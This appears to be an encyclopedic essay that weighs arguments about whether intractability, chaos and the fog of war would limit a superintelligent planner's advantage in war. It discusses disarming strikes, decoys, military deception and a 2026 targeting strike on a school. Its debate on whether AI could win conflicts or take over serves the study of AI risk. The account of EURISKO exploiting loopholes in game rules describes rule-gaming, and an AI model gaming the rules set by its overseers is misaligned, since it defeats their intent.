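1. Fighting a war means planning with hidden information against an opponent.
2. Planning of this kind is intractable or, in some versions, undecidable.
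3. The theorems apply to every planner, however intelligent.
4. Therefore no planner can see far enough through the fog to gain a decisive advantage by intelligence alone.

The premises support only the conclusion that no planner can be sure of quickly finding the best plan in every possible conflict. Most of the dispute is about two further premises needed to conclude that these limits would hold back a far more intelligent planner: that real wars resemble the hardest planning problems, and that a plan somewhat worse than the best gives little advantage.

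### Arguments from complexity

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern sets out a general version of the argument in eight steps and then rejects it. The argument starts from the claim that most tasks an intelligent agent faces, such as solving POMDPs, belong to hard complexity classes. The conclusion is that if such tasks can be solved only when they are small, the best agent will solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals and gain only slightly more from them. Gwern is responding partly to the writer Ramez Naam, who argued that self-improving AI would run into such problems and gave computational chemistry as an example.

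An essay in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) argues more carefully that virtually all interesting inference problems are NP-hard, and that better algorithms usually come from finding some simplifying structure. AI systems could therefore improve themselves rapidly only if they kept discovering such structures. Programs have since made great progress on two of the essay's examples, finding the structure of molecules and proving theorems.

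Edward Geist, a policy researcher at the RAND Corporation, comes closest to the argument about war. In his 2015 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, *Is Artificial Intelligence Really an Existential Threat to Humanity?*, he argued that intractability would probably prevent an unstoppable superintelligence from emerging suddenly. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had shown that answering a query can take exponential time in the worst case, even in simple languages for representing knowledge. A machine might know far more than a person, but it would need longer and longer to use that knowledge.

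The same article describes a program that won a wargame anyway. Players of Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron design fleets of futuristic warships and set them against each other. In 1981 Douglas Lenat entered a fleet designed by a program called EURISKO, which had tested its ideas in simulated battles. The fleet beat every opponent by exploiting loopholes in the rules. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a completely different strategy. Lenat, who had weeded out its many bad ideas, claimed 60% of the credit. EURISKO needed only a fleet that the other players couldn't beat, not the best possible one. But it could experiment with the complete rules of the game, and a commander never has the complete rules of a conflict.

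In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), Geist considers whether AI could combine data from enough sensors to find another country's mobile missile launchers and submarines, which would make a disarming nuclear strike possible. *More Data Is Not the Answer*, Lin's 2025 review of the book, explains Geist's two reasons for doubt. First, some of the data may be false, and deciding which to ignore takes a theory that the data can't supply. Second, many different situations may fit the same data, and although each new sensor rules some of them out, it also adds to the computation needed to combine everything.

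Suppose 20 launchers are moving and two sensors each report 20 positions. There are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10^18, ways to pair the reports, but an algorithm can find the most probable pairing in polynomial time. If a third sensor adds 20 more reports, finding the most probable set of triples is NP-hard in general. More data can therefore make the computation harder, as Geist claims. But the planner can limit the extra work by using the third sensor only where the first two leave the pairing uncertain. And if the launchers are far apart compared with the sensors' errors, very few pairings are plausible.

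The blog post *Missile Defense is NP-Complete* argues that the attacker has the advantage because interceptors are expensive and deciding which ones to fire at which warheads is NP-complete. Ten more interceptors cost $750 million, while ten more warheads or decoys cost a fraction of that. This difference in price, which even a perfect assignment of interceptors would not change, accounts for nearly all of the attacker's advantage. The computational difficulty adds little, because a defender who assigns interceptors one at a time, each to the warhead where it adds most to the expected protection, always gets at least half of the best possible protection and often much more.

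### Arguments from chaos and missing data

Other sceptics reach a similar conclusion without using complexity theory. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) starts from chaotic systems, in which small errors grow exponentially. Weather forecasts are useful for a few days, but after about ten days they are worse than a guess based on the historical climate. If the error doubles every day, each thousandfold improvement in measurement precision extends the forecast by only about ten days, because 2^10 is 1,024.

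A planner with a thousand times as much computing power also gains only a little foresight, but for a different reason. A weather forecaster with unlimited computing power would still fail because the measurements are not precise enough.

A planner may not need an exact forecast, because it can base a good policy on the odds of each outcome. Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of a simple chaotic system are often predictable even when its course is not. In more complicated systems, the odds also change unpredictably, which makes the planner's model wrong. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* replied that a capable system would come up with plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. That is often possible, but avoiding plans that depend on prediction leaves the planner with fewer to choose from.

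Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, apply a similar idea to strategy. They expect AI to surpass people at engineering, hacking and other work with fairly quick feedback. They expect diminishing returns for plans that take years and involve many people, because events become too chaotic for elaborate plans of move and countermove. As evidence, they cite the Swedish army's entrance examinations, in which men who became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors had scored 1.2 above, although the executives earned three times as much. This suggests that top scores aren't essential for leading a large company. It provides little evidence about a planner far beyond the human range, because the sample included only humans.

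Barak and Edelman also argue that an AI general would face a human general who has AI engineers and advisers. Many decisions in a war have short horizons, such as where to aim, which route to take and how to break into a network. If both sides leave those decisions to comparable machines, they differ only in long-term strategy, where Barak and Edelman expect intelligence to matter least.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They argue that these events have a high "irreducible error" and that people's forecasts are already close to that limit. Their claim is about randomness, and they explicitly exclude military AI from their analysis. A reply on LessWrong, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, contends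 that events have disproved, or soon will disprove, their predictions about forecasting and persuasion. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes their broader view that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible.

### Friction

Military writers have long debated the same question under the name "friction", Clausewitz's term for everything that hinders timely and effective action in war. The coalition's quick victory over Iraq in 1991 led some American officers to expect friction to end. Lin quotes the US Air Force's chief of staff, General Ronald Fogelman, who predicted in 1996 that it would become possible to find, track and target anything that moves on the surface of the earth. Admiral William Owens titled his 2001 book *Lifting the Fog of War*.

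In *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War*, Watts (1996) concluded that friction would persist despite advances in technology, for three reasons: people have physical and mental limits that combat makes worse, information is scattered among many places and many minds, and tiny events can change the outcome of a battle. A machine might escape much of the first problem, but the other two concern missing information and chaos, so they would constrain a machine as well. Watts also thought that technology could change how much friction one side faces relative to the other.

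Later writers have mostly agreed. In *Crack in the Foundation*, H. R. McMaster, then a lieutenant colonel in the US Army, criticised the assumption that American forces would have "dominant knowledge" of future battlefields. In *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War*, Gardner (2024) finds that new sensors, networks and computers appear to reduce some kinds of friction but amplify others, and may add new ones.

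### Imperfect plans for ordinary problems

Gwern's first reply to the argument from complexity is that the theorems concern exact solutions that work on every instance, including the worst, and people seldom need those. For example, finding the shortest tour of a set of cities is NP-hard, but by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Lin makes the same point about Geist's book, arguing that a commander may face only average cases and that a nearly optimal picture of the battlefield may be good enough. *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further, denying that complexity theory implies anything practical about the limits of AI.

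As a commenter on the LessWrong version of *Complexity No Bar to AI* argues, complexity is still a decent guide to how hard a problem is, particularly the average-case complexity of finding an approximate answer. Lusena and colleagues proved that settling for an approximate answer doesn't make the worst case any easier for POMDPs in general. A planner therefore has to rely on the problem having some helpful structure, as well as on a nearly optimal plan being good enough.

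An opponent can try to mislead a more intelligent planner and make its planning problem harder. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019) points out that combining data from many sensors requires approximations that sometimes give wrong answers, and that an opponent could look for inputs that cause such errors. But an opponent can't make a war arbitrarily hard to compute, because its forces need fuel, roads and orders, which leave patterns. It can use encryption to make its messages computationally hard to read, but encryption doesn't hide the movement of its trucks.

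How good a plan has to be depends on its aim. In a conventional battle, a strike that destroys 45 of an enemy's 50 missile launchers is a great success. In a disarming nuclear strike, the remaining five could destroy several cities. If the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, and these chances are independent, its chance of destroying all 50 is only about 61%. To raise that to 95%, it would need a 99.9% chance against each one. A plan for such a strike has to be almost certain to work, and this requirement is far closer to what the hardness theorems assume than the requirements for most military plans are.

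### A lead over the opponent

The theorems limit both sides, so they don't determine who wins. Gwern quotes Scott Aaronson's remark that robots could defeat humanity without solving NP problems in polynomial time. They would only need imperfect methods that are better than ours. Complexity classes also leave out constant factors, which can decide the outcome of a conflict.

Suppose a missile launcher may drive off at any moment and does so once an hour on average. An attacker spots it, takes 90 minutes to plan a strike, and fires a missile that flies for 30 minutes. The launcher is still there with probability e^−2, or about 0.14. If the attacker could plan instantly with the same sensor and missile, its information would be only 30 minutes old when the missile arrived, and the probability would rise to e^−0.5, or about 0.61. More intelligence couldn't raise it further without a faster missile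 or one that is closer.

Small advantages can also add up. Gwern calculates from chess ratings that the best program of 2016 would have scored about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would have a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match. Similarly, a side with a 0.55 probability of winning each of 101 independent engagements has a 0.84 probability of winning most of them. But engagements in a war aren't independent, and one disaster may end the war. Small advantages also can't add up for a planner with only one attempt.

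Extra thinking time may also bring a smaller lead than expected. After the last doubling of its thinking time, the Fog of War chess program Obscuro scored only 52.3% against the same program with half the time. If every further doubling helped as much, a thousandfold increase would give a score of about 72% by the usual rating formula. The gains were already shrinking, so the true figure is probably lower. But this estimate is for one program given more time. A planner with better methods might gain far more, as EURISKO did by finding a kind of fleet that nobody else had considered.

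Gwern's broadest evidence that diminishing returns can still produce large effects is a comparison between humans and cats. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 113 times as many as a cat's 760 million. Each additional neuron presumably contributed less than the one before, yet humans have remade the planet. Barak and Edelman instead attribute most of the growth in human power since hunter-gatherer times to language, printing and accumulated knowledge, because human brains have stayed much the same. On that view, a lone superhuman planner would lack much of what made humans powerful, unless it could draw on human knowledge or work with many copies of itself, both of which current AI systems can do.

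Greater intelligence gives a planner no advantage against some defences, such as hiding the depot at random among sites that look the same. It does help when the opponent randomises badly, because people are poor at being random and armies have habits. Lin mentions analysts who think AI could help to find mobile launchers by learning the routines and doctrine that determine where they go. A defender can remove much of that advantage by choosing sites with a random number generator, as long as all the sites are equally usable.

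### Changing the problem

A planner that can't solve a problem can sometimes replace it with an easier one. Gwern's examples include warehouse operators who put barcodes on the floor so that their robots can always locate themselves. The physicist Freeman Dyson paraphrased John von Neumann's hopes for the weather as "All processes that are unstable we shall control."

Intelligence agencies do the same with codes. Trying every 128-bit key is hopeless, but Gwern lists many ways the US National Security Agency has avoided having to. It has planted hardware in computers in the mail, tapped cables between data centres and used legal orders to obtain private keys. Gwern concludes that the difficulty of factoring large numbers is often among the least important influences on whether a system is secure.

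In a war, a planner can change the problem in at least three ways. It can gather more information, for example with more drones or a source on the enemy's staff. It can force the opponent to reveal itself, perhaps by attacking a bridge that the opponent has to defend. The sweeps of the king and queen in Fog of War chess do something similar. And it can keep enough strength in reserve that it doesn't need a precise plan.

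Suppose an enemy will attack one of eight sites, and it takes three units to hold a site. A defender who can't predict the target or move units in time needs 24 units. If one unit can delay the attack until help arrives, the defender needs only one at each site and two in a central reserve, or ten in all. With this reserve, predicting the target is almost useless. Similarly, a searcher looking for a depot that could be at any of eight sites doesn't need a sensor if it has eight patrols, because it can visit every site at once.

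Numbers can also make up for lower quality. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes a RAND report from January 2026 in which a swarm of 950 cheap drones beats a better-equipped opponent. The calculation uses a model from the First World War era. In the best-known model of that kind, Lanchester's square law, a force's strength is the quality of its units times the square of their number, so doubling the number of units adds as much strength as making each one four times as good.

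Drones, patrols and reserves are material resources, however, and a more intelligent planner doesn't automatically have more of them. The opponent can also restore the uncertainty by opening more depot sites. If it adds eight, eight patrols find the depot only half the time. When a fake site is cheaper than a patrol, the opponent can keep adding sites for longer than the planner can keep adding patrols, and the planner's intelligence doesn't change either price.

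Gwern would reply that humans came to control so many resources through intelligence, and that an AI could acquire more hardware the same way. Over years, a planner that is better at research, manufacturing or theft might outproduce its rivals. It would then win mainly because it had more sensors and weapons, and any opponent with equal means would still face the fog of war.

### Does AI favour hiding or finding?

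The two sides in this debate expect AI to have opposite effects on the fog of war. Scharre, in *Hyperwar*, thinks forces will find it increasingly hard to hide because AI can process large amounts of information. Lin cites several analysts who fear that AI could expose submarines and mobile missiles. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have suggested that the prospect of a rival developing superintelligence could create windows of opportunity for a disarming preventive strike.

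Geist and Blumenthal think AI could help the hider at least as much. In one method they describe, one network generates fakes and a second tries to detect them, and each improves by competing with the other. This method produces realistic pictures of people who don't exist, and it could produce false radar or radio signatures of military targets. They call an automated system for planning such deceptions a "fog of war machine". Such a machine could also add oddities to a force's genuine radio traffic, so that an enemy never gets a clean set of real examples for learning to tell real signals from fake ones.

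In the depot problem, a planner with a perfect sensor for the depot's signature always finds the depot. If the opponent puts a convincing decoy at one other site, the planner's chance of finding the depot on a single visit falls to 0.5. With decoys at all seven other sites, it falls to 0.125, the same as with no sensor. More computing power can't improve these odds unless the sensor picks up a difference between the decoys and the real depot that the planner has overlooked.

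Hiders also know more than attackers about what they are hiding. Lin points out that a country can test countermeasures against simulated attacks on its own launchers, while an attacker has to guess at both the launchers and the countermeasures. Hiders have used countermeasures many times before. For example, aircraft crews responded to radar by jamming it, flying low and releasing chaff, clouds of metal strips that produce false echoes.

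Finding mobile targets has so far been harder than its advocates expected. In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition struggled to find Iraq's Scud missile launchers despite overwhelming superiority in the air and in information, according to War on the Rocks. That was long before modern AI and cheap drones, so it is weak evidence about the future. Scharre expects finders to gain, and expects decoys and deception to become more valuable as a result. The RAND report treats hiding versus finding as one of four competitions that AI could reshape. It advises the United States to use AI for deception as well as for mass, according to the MIT Security Studies Program's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*.

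The answer probably depends on the target. A large headquarters that emits radio signals and receives daily supplies is hard to disguise from a planner that can combine every trace it leaves. A single truck among thousands of similar trucks is much easier to hide, and a submarine is easier still as long as the sea conceals it from most sensors. Geist and Blumenthal expect countries to feel less secure because they will be less able to tell who has the advantage.

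### The strike on a school in Minab

A recent case shows that a failure in war may have little to do with computational difficulty. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had released no findings by 26 November, so the cause remains unsettled.

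If the reports about outdated intelligence are correct, the planners had a false belief about the building, and a better plan based on the same data would have had the same flaw. A recent photograph or a phone call might have corrected that belief. If officials also ignored warnings, someone in the organisation had the right information, but the people who chose the target either didn't receive it or weren't persuaded by it. This is what Watts meant by information scattered among many minds.

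Speed may have made such errors harder to catch. A thousand targets in 24 hours is about one every 86 seconds. Software can list targets at that rate, but checking whether each building's record is still accurate requires a new observation of that building.
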